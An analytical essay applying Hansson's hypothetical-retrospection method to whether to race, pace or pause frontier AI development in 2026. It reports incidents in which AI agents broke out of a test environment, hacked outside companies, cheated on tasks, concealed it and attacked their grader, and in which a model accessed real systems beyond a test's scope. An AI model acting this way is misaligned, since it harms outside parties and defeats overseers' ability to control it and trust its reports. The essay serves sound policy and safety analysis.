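# Judging Racing Versus Pausing Frontier AI Development by Hypothetical Retrospection

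## The choice over the pace of frontier AI

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building better ones. A few companies lead that work, most of them American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, people inside and outside those companies have argued over whether to speed up, keep the current pace, slow down or stop, and in the second half of 2026 the argument reached the White House.

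Whoever chooses the pace of frontier AI must do so without knowing how the choice will turn out. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised a method for such choices called hypothetical retrospection. The chooser imagines looking back from each of several possible futures and asks whether the decision was defensible, given what there was good reason to believe at the time. Applying the method to the pace of AI requires knowing the options, who is choosing, and which futures to look back from.

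Much of the disagreement stems from how developers make these models. Rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line, they train it with a program that adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model's outputs score well. They then have to experiment to find out what they have built. Misalignment is a gap between the goals a system pursues and the goals its developers intended. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state safety laws gave recent examples of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. Such behaviour is a nuisance that engineers can correct in a weak system, but they might not get the chance to correct it in a system that plans better than its overseers do.

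Pace matters because safety research takes time, and much of it can't begin until the model it studies exists. If each new model arrives before researchers understand the last one, they are always studying an outdated system. AI now also helps build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could further shorten the time between models. But delay also does harm. People wait longer for medicines that would help them, and a developer that slows down may lose the lead to one that does not. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology withholds its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. So a person can take misalignment very seriously and still oppose a slowdown, if they think a less careful developer would take the lead.

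### From the 2023 letter to the November 2026 principles

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter whose signatories included Elon Musk. They asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, publicly and verifiably for at least six months. They also wrote, in a passage Longterm Wiki reproduces, that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable, and that larger possible effects require greater confidence. The laboratories did not stop, and Amodei still thinks the letter came too early.

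Another early proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together only if they find them. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that laboratories should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. The sample is small, and the question does not define "sufficiently dangerous", which rival companies would be most likely to dispute.

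By the summer of 2026, some developers were making similar proposals themselves. In early June, Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, and suggested a globally coordinated agreement to pause temporarily or at least slow down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

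The employees made a fairly modest request, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of the whole frontier, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that the world lacks these tools, and that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

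Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons for writing it, the speed at which AI was now helping to build AI and an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies. Amodei proposed three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
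2. Coordination among democracies. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some forms of such coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and with attention to how anyone would verify compliance.

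The first step matters to the other two because companies and states have little reason to hold back based on promises that nobody can check.

The heads of other large AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk of xAI, soon joined the call for a slowdown, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Altman had already moved partway toward this position in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes him as a leading proponent of acceleration, and quotes him as saying after the incident that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden itself. The executives risked little by agreeing publicly, since none of them committed to a date or a speed.

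On 29 September President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord concerns frontier models in general, since "super intelligence" is the term Trump ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team that checks whether the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they identify. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly on standards, and acknowledged that it might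 eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Amodei later cited the accord as support for embedded evaluators, and its outside auditor resembles his first step, although an auditor need not have an employee's access. None of the terms Mascellino lists limits how fast a company may build. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Within days Trump had turned down calls to cooperate with Beijing, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although his administration had just taken steps towards a hotline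 with China for reporting AI incidents.

On 30 November Amodei published an early outline for legislation, based on five principles, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would keep recursive self-improvement from running its full course, and the fifth principle is to pace the frontier as a whole. He wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, so states could go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even when they have complied with the law. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

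The most concrete part is the speed limit, a waiting period between completing a new frontier model and using it in research on the next one. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), which cites Reuters for the figure. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days and may lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

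The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Dario Amodei's voluntary 14-day wait for each new model would achieve next to nothing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the take-off of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the real delay would be smaller because Anthropic's researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. Six waits at the 60-day legal minimum that Amodei proposes would total 360 days, which begins to look like the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September would greatly reduce the risk. His voluntary measure therefore falls well short of his own target, though he calls it a first small step.

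### Five options

These proposals, and the policies they oppose, come down to five options.

Accelerating means speeding up capability work to arrive first. The Trump administration comes closest to this position. According to Basu, Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy and has vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution.

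Continuing means developing frontier AI at the pace competition sets, with whatever safety work that pace allows. The White House Accord falls under this option. Basu sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and a company could follow all of them without falling behind its rivals.

Pacing means continuing to develop frontier AI while limiting the speed so that safety work can keep up. Amodei takes this position, and he says explicitly that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. A company can pace alone, as Anthropic has begun to do, or an agreement or a law can impose the limit on everyone.

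In a unilateral pause, one developer or country stops advancing the frontier while others continue. Altman said that the July incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Axios reported. That pause was a response to an accident in OpenAI's own systems and hardly a policy for the frontier, but it shows that a leading company can stop by itself when it is alarmed enough. Anthropic's six-week postponement is similar, but it fits better under pacing because the company delayed one project and kept working on others.

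In a coordinated pause, all leading developers and countries stop under an agreement that others can check. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted one, and Anthropic raised the possibility in June 2026, although Amodei wrote in November that pausing is infeasible and undesirable. Häggström holds that only a stop is enough. He compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver who slows down can still go over the edge.

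### Who is choosing

"Should we pause?" has no single answer while "we" might be a company, a government or a coalition.

A company can accelerate, continue, pace its own work or pause its own work. It can only propose a coordinated pause, promise to join one and let inspectors in, because such a pause also depends on others. The Axios headline describes this difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose every laboratory would rather they all slowed down than that none did. Each still does better by pressing on, because it gains the lead if the others slow down and avoids falling behind if they don't. So they all press on, even though they would all have preferred to slow down together. The model is a simplification, since a company with a comfortable lead can give up a few weeks of it and stay in front.

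A government has more options. It can legislate for every developer on its territory, give companies legal protection to coordinate, restrict exports of advanced chips and negotiate with other states, but it cannot bind a foreign rival that refuses to sign an agreement. A coalition can choose the coordinated pause if its members trust the inspections. A coalition of only companies from democratic countries, as in Amodei's second step, still has a competitor outside it.

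These differences affect what each chooser could later say in its own defence. A company that continued could argue that a less careful rival would have taken its place, and that the law stood in the way of an agreement. This defence is weaker if the company also neglected what it could have done alone, such as giving evaluators access or accepting a short wait. A government could hardly blame the law, because it had the power to change it. It could blame a foreign rival for refusing to cooperate, but only if it had asked, which is why Trump's rejection of cooperation with China matters. A coalition of all the leading developers and states could not blame competition, but it would have to justify a delay to sick people who had no say in the decision and who might have lived with an earlier cure.

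### Four kinds of future

Four outcomes recur in the published arguments. In a takeover, humans irreversibly lose control to AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. In rival dominance, a competitor gains a decisive lead and uses it to impose its will. Who counts as the rival depends on who is choosing; for the US government it is usually China, and for a company it may be another company. In lost benefits, the cures and economic growth that AI could have brought come late or never. In a safe transition, people build very powerful AI, keep control of it and enjoy much of what it offers.

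Takeover, a rival's victory, lost benefits and safety can each follow any of the five options. Advocates on every side write roughly as if each option had its own future, with racing leading to takeover, pausing to a rival's victory or lost benefits, and pacing to safety. But a takeover can come after a coordinated pause, if a secret project carries on or developers resume having learned too little, or after a unilateral pause, from a laboratory that never stopped. A rival can win even if the chooser races as fast as it can, by having better researchers or stealing the finished model. Acceleration can also lead to the loss of the benefits it was meant to bring forward, for instance if a disaster turns the public against the technology and legislators ban it for a generation.

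A good outcome doesn't show that the choice was justified either. If alignment proves easier than expected, a company that raced with hardly any precautions may reach a safe transition, even though it had no good reason to expect one when it chose to race.

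## How hypothetical retrospection works

After a serious accident, the company responsible rarely says that it was an acceptable part of a policy that does more good than harm. The company usually regrets not doing more to prevent it, or blames someone else. In *Hypothetical Retrospection*, Hansson (2007) takes this as evidence against the standard method of deciding about risks.

The standard method is to maximise expected utility. A decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the highest total. In risk analysis, "risk" often means such a product, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. By this measure, if all lives count equally, a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people will die is as bad as the certain death of one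 person. Hansson objects that this arithmetic gives no extra weight to avoiding unlikely catastrophes. It also ignores whether the people exposed to a risk agreed to it and whether they bear more than their fair share.

Hansson also objects that people abandon expected-utility reasoning once an accident happens. If they applied it consistently, they would defend many accidents as acceptable consequences of a good policy. Accident investigation boards are instructed to ask what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat, not whether an expected-utility calculation could justify the accident. Hansson concludes that expected-utility maximisation is unstable, and he wants a method whose verdicts people can still stand by after things go wrong.

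The evidence for this complaint is fairly thin. Hansson gives no count of what companies have said after accidents, and a company facing lawsuits has reasons to apologise or shift blame whatever it thinks about expected utility. His aim doesn't depend on that evidence, though. Someone who exposes others to danger should be able to justify the decision to them if they get hurt. Hansson gives a short version for risk managers: "make a decision that you can defend also if an accident happens."

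### Looking back without hindsight

People already use a simple form of the method when they tell a friend, "Don't do that, you'll regret it." Someone who thinks about tomorrow's hangover may drink less tonight. The simple form works well when the consequences are practically certain. When they aren't, several courses of events could follow the decision, and Hansson calls each one a branch. He follows a branch only up to a certain date, from which the chooser looks back on the decision.

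People can regret a decision that was right, so regret is the wrong test. Hansson gives the example of someone who declines to invest their savings in a high-risk company that booms half a year later. The person may wish they had invested and still see that they did the right thing given what they knew. To avoid all such regret, they would have had to buy shares in every risky company that might boom, and they would have regretted that too when most of them failed. Hansson therefore separates regret about how things turned out from the judgement that one already had a reason, at the time, to choose differently, and counts only that judgement against a decision.

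When choosers imagine looking back on a decision, they judge it by what they knew when they made it, not by what they learned later. Hansson's summary of the method refers to what the chooser was justified in believing, so sincere belief is not enough. If a company believed its product was safe only because it had avoided testing it, the company could hardly plead ignorance afterwards.

The chooser also applies the moral values they hold now, even if they expect to hold different ones later. Hansson's reason is that only present values bind a person at present. If a government expects future citizens to forgive a reckless gamble because they will have grown up with its benefits, it can't count that forgiveness in the gamble's favour. But Hansson thinks it is often reasonable to take changes in mere preferences into account, and he admits that the line between values and preferences is not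 always clear.

The judgement covers the whole branch, including the events that led to the outcome. If a company reaches a safe and prosperous future by deceiving inspectors, it still has to answer for the deception.

Finally, someone looking back from one branch may consider what could have happened in the others. Hansson gives the example of a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a building used only temporarily. The alarm never goes off before the owner gives up the building. The money was still well spent, because when the owner made the decision there could have been a fire, in which the alarm would have saved lives.

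Now suppose there is a fire. The owner may wish they had bought a sprinkler system, which would have been far more effective but also far more expensive. They can still defend not buying it, because a future without a fire was much more probable, and in that future the cost of the sprinklers would have ruled out other investments. An option can be acceptable in every branch because each one allows this kind of defence. Without it, any unneeded precaution would look wasteful in hindsight, and any omission that led to harm would look negligent.

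### Which futures to look back from

Nobody can examine every possible future, so for each option, Hansson has the chooser look for the future in which that option would be hardest to defend. He calls this approach "refutationist" because it resembles the way a scientist tests a hypothesis by trying to prove it wrong.

This rule prevents people from comparing the best future of their favourite option with the worst futures of the others. An advocate of racing to build frontier AI has to imagine a takeover that happened because developers raced. An advocate of a unilateral pause has to imagine that a less careful rival used the pause to get ahead. Each must then defend the choice from within that future, and it is not enough on its own to reply that things would probably turn out differently.

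Hansson adds that the chooser should compare options at a date when the same kinds of facts are known about each. Suppose someone can have 10,000 euros a month from now, or a lottery ticket that has a 50% chance of winning 30,000 euros a year from now and otherwise wins nothing. If they look back after one month, they know what the cash brought them but not whether the ticket won. They should look back after a year, when they know both results. The same problem arises with a pause in AI development, because a delayed product launch is visible within months, while a disaster that the pause prevented might have taken years to happen.

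According to Hansson, the search seldom has to go far into the future. The further ahead the chooser looks, the less certain it is what difference the choice will have made, so the branches tend to differ less in value. This is plausible for a building or a factory, whose effects fade or mix with those of many other decisions, but less so for a choice that could end in permanent loss of human control, because that difference would not fade. Hansson limits his claim to typical cases, though, and when the chooser is no longer there to look back, he lets an imagined evaluator with the chooser's moral standards do so instead.

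### The decision rule and the fallback

Hansson's rule is to choose an option that is morally acceptable when judged from every future that could follow it, if there is one. Acceptable means permissible, which is a lower standard than best. If several options pass, the chooser may take any of them, even if some are morally better than others.

Sometimes no option passes. Hansson expects this mostly in conflicts with high stakes. When an accident happens that everyone thought very improbable, people almost always learn something from it and find something they should have done differently. The accident is also a reason to ask whether they were justified in thinking it so improbable. But the measures that would have satisfied them might have been too expensive and cumbersome to defend in the likelier futures where no accident happens. Hansson regards this as a kind of moral dilemma. The chooser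 should then get as close as possible to full acceptability by taking the option whose worst degree of unacceptability is lowest.

In symbols, let u(a, b) be how unacceptable option a is when seen from branch b, with 0 meaning that it violates no moral requirement at all. The rule has two parts:

1. If some option a has u(a, b) = 0 in every branch b that can follow it, choose such an option.
2. Otherwise, find the largest value of u(a, b) for each option, and choose an option for which this largest value is smallest. That is, minimise max u(a, b), taking the maximum over b.

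The factory owner's choice shows how this works. Hansson gives no numbers for it, so the grades below are invented. A higher grade means a choice is harder to defend.

| Option | Seen from a future without a fire | Seen from a future with a fire | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install nothing | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Install an alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Install sprinklers | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The alarm gets a 0 in both futures, so the owner should install it. Installing nothing gets a 1 even if there is no fire, because the owner risked the workers' lives and was lucky. The sprinklers get a 2 without a fire because they used up money the owner badly needed for something else.

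Suppose instead that the building is a hospital ward whose patients can't walk out by themselves. An alarm would help them much less, so its grade in a fire might rise from 0 to 3. If the other grades stay the same, no option is acceptable in both futures and the fallback applies. The worst grades are now 4 for installing nothing, 3 for the alarm and 2 for the sprinklers, so the hospital should install sprinklers, even though it will probably never use them and will have less money for treatment.

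The fallback resembles maximin, a well-known rule that picks the option with the least bad worst outcome and, in its standard form, ignores probability. But Hansson's grades measure how far the decision was to blame rather than how bad the outcome was, and he says they should take account of the probabilities known when the decision was made. A terrible outcome can therefore carry a low grade if the chooser had good reason to think it almost impossible. The fallback does not automatically favour the AI option with the least frightening worst case, because someone still has to judge how far the choice was to blame.

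Hansson does not explain how to assign the grades, and he calls his formula "somewhat overexact". He offers the method as a framework for moral argument and leaves the moral standards to its users. Two people with different moral views could therefore follow every step correctly and still assign different grades. Hansson compares the method to one part of the political philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, the procedure for reasoning about fair rules, which is separable from the principles of justice themselves.

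Hansson argues that imagined hindsight makes moral reflection more serious and concrete, in reply to the objection that it adds nothing to thinking about the options directly. He also suggests that it might help opponents agree. In his experience of risk management, people who disagree after an accident argue mostly about who should have prevented it, and much less about what should have been done. He had no data on whether imagined accidents have the same effect, and left the question open.

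### Probability and moral leeway

Probabilities can enter the argument, although Hansson does not weight everything by them. If a precaution is useful in only one branch, people can argue for or against it by showing that the branch is likely or unlikely, without giving an exact figure. Some events are too uncertain for anyone to give them a meaningful probability, but people may still be able to say that one is more plausible than another.

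He also accepts that expected values are often a good guide where someone can calculate them meaningfully. Suppose a country aims to reduce traffic deaths, and expects 300 a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. A government that left them optional would have to look back on about 100 more deaths every year. This argument is strong because there are so many road accidents. The effects of chance largely cancel out over thousands of crashes, so the real totals should be close to the expected ones.

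Hansson says that the seat-belt argument does not carry over to case-by-case decisions about unique or very rare events. If a government gambles once on an outcome that could be disastrous, there is no long series of similar gambles over which the results can average out. The transition to very powerful AI looks like a gamble of this kind. Defenders of expected utility can reply that maximising it is still the most consistent way to act on one's beliefs, even in a single case. Hansson's point doesn't refute them, but it removes one of their best reasons, that maximising expected value reliably gives better results over time.

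The quality of a probability estimate matters as well as its size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the failure rate of a machine part that engineers have used for years with experts' estimates for a new type of part. The estimate for the new part is much less certain and needs continual updating, although decision theorists may treat both as known probabilities to simplify a problem.

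Hansson concludes from this difference that moral leeway, the range of morally permissible options, usually widens as uncertainty grows. Suppose a doctor can prescribe either of two drugs that differ only in their chance of curing the patient, which an expert committee estimates at 70% for drug A and 80% for drug B. If the estimates are well founded and fit this patient, the doctor is probably obliged to prescribe drug B. If they are shaky, the doctor has a much stronger case for being free to choose either. A similar idea underlies an influential defence of clinical trials, which holds that researchers may assign patients to treatments at random because nobody yet knows which treatment is better.

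Suppose one person says that AI developers must pause because the chance of a takeover is 10%, and another says that they must race because it is one in a million. Hansson's argument weakens both claims if neither person can show that their figure is reliable. But he describes only a general tendency, and says that uncertainty can have other moral effects too. The doctor in his example chooses between two drugs that are both reasonable treatments. If one of them might also poison the whole town, uncertainty about that risk would hardly make the doctor freer to prescribe it.

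### Risks to people who did not choose them

Standard risk-benefit analysis adds up everyone's risks and benefits and accepts a project if the benefits are larger. It makes no difference who bears the risks and who receives the benefits, so one person's gain can cancel out another person's loss. Hansson thinks this is hard to defend, because ordinary morality does not let anyone inflict even a minor loss on an unwilling person simply to gain something bigger for themselves. It also matters a great deal whether someone who hopes to make a fortune risks their own life or somebody else's.

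He therefore proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions, meaning a right that holds unless there are strong enough reasons to override it. A right without exceptions would make social life impossible, since every driver endangers pedestrians and every smoking chimney slightly raises the neighbours' risk of lung disease.

One possible exception, used in some legal contexts, is to allow a risk that an average, reasonable person would accept if they would get both its benefits and its downsides. Hansson finds this too lax because some people are more cautious than average, and the majority's willingness to accept a risk does not entitle anyone to impose it on those people.

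The exception he prefers rests on mutual benefit. Other people may expose me to some danger by driving near me, and in exchange I may drive near them. The risks exchanged can be of different kinds. A person who never travels by car may have to put up with traffic in return for being allowed to use a wood stove with unusually unhealthy smoke. On this view, people may expose someone to a risk if the risk belongs to a shared system of taking and imposing risks from which that person benefits. Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) adds that the system must be equitable. Someone who gains slightly from an arrangement that puts most of the danger on them could still object to it.

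Under this standard, AI developers need more than a large total benefit to justify the risk. Hardly any of the people a takeover would harm chose to develop frontier AI. A company that defends its pace by citing future cures and economic growth would have to show that the people it puts at risk can expect to share in those benefits on fair terms. The same standard applies to a pause, which would make some sick people wait longer for cures. Hansson's right therefore doesn't by itself favour stopping, but any defence of either option has to address how risks and benefits are distributed.

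### Later versions of the method

In his 2007 paper, Hansson intended the method for moral argument in general and discussed risks to other people within the same framework. "Reflecting on the Future", a chapter of his book *The Ethics of Risk* (Hansson, 2013), has a narrower scope. It covers risks that concern only the person who takes them, choices made unselfishly on another's behalf, and groups whose members share the risks and benefits equally. It leaves conflicts between people for later chapters. The choice over the pace of AI does not fit any of the chapter's three cases well, so the 2007 version is more natural to apply here.

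The book may also give probability a larger role. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) base their account of the method on it in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*. In their account, the chooser searches for the most probable developments that are hard to defend and, if no option is acceptable throughout, should maximise acceptability in the most probable branches. The 2007 rules don't limit either step to the most probable cases. The change would matter greatly for AI, because a chooser who thought a takeover improbable might leave it out of the comparison, however bad it would be.

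Kolker and his co-authors wanted a procedure that a computer could use to make ethical decisions. Their program compares the possible outcomes of each action and looks for "negative retrospection", their term for a justified complaint about a decision. A complaint is justified only if the outcome violated a moral principle that an outcome of another action did not violate, and the chosen action was more likely than the other to violate it. The second condition means that bad luck alone does not justify a complaint.

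One trial of the program involves an automated university library. A student is revising the night before a test, and the system can see that all the other students borrowed the same book. If the system recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student will use it. The student has a 70% chance of passing with the book and 30% without it, so a recommendation raises the overall chance of passing from 30% to 54%. But recommending the book also uses the other students' data without their consent, and there is a 5% chance that they find out.

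If passing is all that matters, the program recommends the book. A student who fails anyway has no complaint against the recommendation, because it gave them the better chance. The program changes its choice if the other students' discovery counts as five times as bad as passing is good. When a strict rule against misusing data is added and passing still has value, both actions can give ground for complaint. Recommending the book breaks the rule in every outcome, while ignoring it gives ground for complaint only if the student fails, which has a probability of 70%. The program therefore ignores the book, because a justified complaint is less likely.

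In the last step, Kolker and colleagues choose the action with the highest total probability of acceptable outcomes, which is the same as minimising the probability of a justified complaint. Hansson's 2007 fallback is instead to compare how serious the worst complaint against each action is.

In the hospital example, the two fallbacks lead to different choices. If the chance of a fire is 1% and every grade above 0 counts as a justified complaint, the alarm leads to a complaint in 1% of cases and the sprinklers in 99%, because the sprinklers waste money whenever there is no fire. Minimising the probability of a complaint therefore leads to the alarm, while Hansson's fallback leads to the sprinklers because wasting the money is less serious than leaving helpless patients without protection.

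*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the program to plans with several steps. Its main example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simplest version, Hal has a 16% chance of surviving if he waits two hours for his next delivery. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both of them live and a 25% chance that Carla dies. A principle that counts only deaths favours stealing, while an absolute rule against theft favours waiting. The people responsible for the system can rank one principle above the other. If they rank them equally, the program picks the plan with the least "non-acceptability", which is calculated by multiplying the number of complaints against each outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the results. The researchers note that their program looks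 back only from the end of each course of events, whereas Hansson also allows the chooser to look back from points along the way.

Their fallback is more practical than Hansson's because it doesn't require grading how unacceptable a decision was. But it needs at least a rough probability for every outcome, and it gives minor and grave complaints equal weight. Both are drawbacks for a choice about frontier AI, where the probabilities are disputed and the possible complaints range from a late product to the loss of human control.

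## What a decision-maker can justifiably believe now

To judge the pace of frontier AI development by hypothetical retrospection, we first have to establish what a decision-maker could justifiably believe in December 2026. The available evidence includes several well-documented incidents, outside measurements of one company's progress, and forecasts that differ by more than a decade. There is almost no evidence on how much an extra month of safety research would reduce the danger.

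### What AI agents did in 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision, such as by writing and running its own programs. In the July incident that helped prompt Amodei's essay, a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were cheating on their tasks and concealed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Amodei writes that they also tried to hack the grader that scored them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Even so, X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

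Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its model Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Breaking into a system is less alarming if the model has been told it is fake, but Anthropic seems to have overstated this point. It told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from the claim, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

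In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error can't explain what happened. The test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the result can't be used to estimate how often a customer's model would do the same.

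After these incidents, nobody can justifiably believe that today's agents reliably stay within their instructions. But cheating to score well on a task, as OpenAI's agents did, falls far short of a takeover, in which agents would have to keep control permanently while people tried to stop them.

### How fast the models are improving

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with clear measures of success.

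Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

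If the estimate is right, safety researchers have about half as long as before to study each step in capability, unless AI speeds up their work by as much. They may soon have even less time. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Even METR's staff, who saw it, thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

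Anthropic's leaders can therefore justifiably believe things that a senator cannot. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version, which METR read, was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. A government could later defend its decision by saying it had relied on the public version, but Anthropic could not use that defence because it had recorded its doubts in the unpublished one.

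The evidence may also get worse as the stakes rise. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's models already score near the top of many existing benchmarks, which leaves less room for those tests to show further progress.

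### Why METR thinks the present risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned without the company having noticed. Anthropic also expects its safeguards to prevent much of the harm that misaligned models might do.

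In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Their main reason, unlike Anthropic's, was that the models were not yet capable enough, and they relied less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, since it rested only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

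Limited capability is a reassuring reason to continue development, but it gets weaker with every new model. If a company continues at full speed because its July models could not have caused a catastrophe, that reason hardly justifies doing the same the following spring. The company would have to check again before each large step, and be willing to stop if a catastrophe had become possible.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and agreed with the claim but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Under Hansson's rules, such evidence can't justify the original release, even if it shows that the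 decision turned out fine. Anthropic may have had better reasons that it did not publish.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches a similarly mixed verdict on the August report. METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

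### What experts expect

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents targeted their grader, fits that concern, but it doesn't show how likely a takeover is.

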